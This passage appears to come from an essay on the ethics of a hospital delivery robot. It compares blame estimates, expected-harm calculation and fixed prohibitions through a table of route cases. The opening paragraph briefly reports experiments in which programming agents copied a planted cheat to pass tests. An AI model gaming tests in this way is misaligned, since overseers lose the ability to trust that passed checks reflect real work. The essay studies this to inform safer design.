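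This evidence is also indirect. The agents had no blame model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents may have copied the cheat partly because it showed them how to pass the test. Still, hospital records could have a similar effect. If the system marks an on-time delivery as successful even though the robot bumped into two visitors, other robots that learn from the record could conclude that bumping into people is acceptable. The record should include the collisions, and a delivery that caused one should not count as a success.

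If the hospital stopped its robot from learning from criticism, it would lose a useful source of corrections. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots will make mistakes around people and therefore need an internal state, "machine guilt", that makes them revise their behaviour when people blame them. The hospital could instead let criticism change the weight on collisions only within limits. A minimum of 2 would keep the robot out of the corridor even if the whole ward stopped caring about falls. A maximum of 20 would stop a run of complaints from pushing the weight above 30, where the robot would always wait. People outside the ward, including former patients and visitors, should help set these limits.

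### Comparing blame, expected harm and prohibitions

The designer can run the same cases with two simpler methods. One picks the option with the lowest weighted expected harm. The other bars the robot from entering the corridor when its camera shows a crowd, then picks the remaining option with the highest task value. The blame column uses the original calculation, without the remedies.

| Case | Lowest blame | Lowest expected harm | Prohibition |
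|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Detour and waiting each cost 9 | Corridor | Detour | Detour |
| The ward hears of only 30% of corridor falls | Corridor | Detour | Detour |
| The robot puts the corridor's collision risk at 0.02 instead of 0.10 | Corridor | Corridor | Detour |
| The detour is closed | Corridor | Corridor | Waiting |

Expected harm does at least as well as blame in every row. It does not depend on the burden to the robot or on who is watching. But both methods fail when the risk estimate is wrong, because both use it. The prohibition still works in that case because it depends on the camera image.

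When the detour is closed, obeying the prohibition increases expected harm, because waiting has an expected harm of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for using the corridor. The hospital could add an exception for urgent medicine when there is no other route, but somebody has to foresee each exception and decide what it covers.

Estimating blame has an advantage when the designer has forgotten a kind of harm. Suppose the robot finds a shortcut through a bay where nurses are washing patients. It would not hit anyone, and the medicine would arrive early. The harm calculation covers only falls and late doses, so it favours the shortcut, and the rule about crowded corridors allows it. A blame model trained on the reactions of patients and nurses would probably predict strong disapproval, because few people want a robot with a camera passing them while they are undressed.

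Once the designer knows about the problem, they can add loss of privacy to the harm calculation or the list of prohibitions. The hospital could therefore choose the route with the least expected harm, forbid the few risks it would never accept, and use the blame model as a check. If the least harmful option has a surprisingly high blame estimate, somebody should find out whether the observers are prejudiced or something is missing from the harm calculation.
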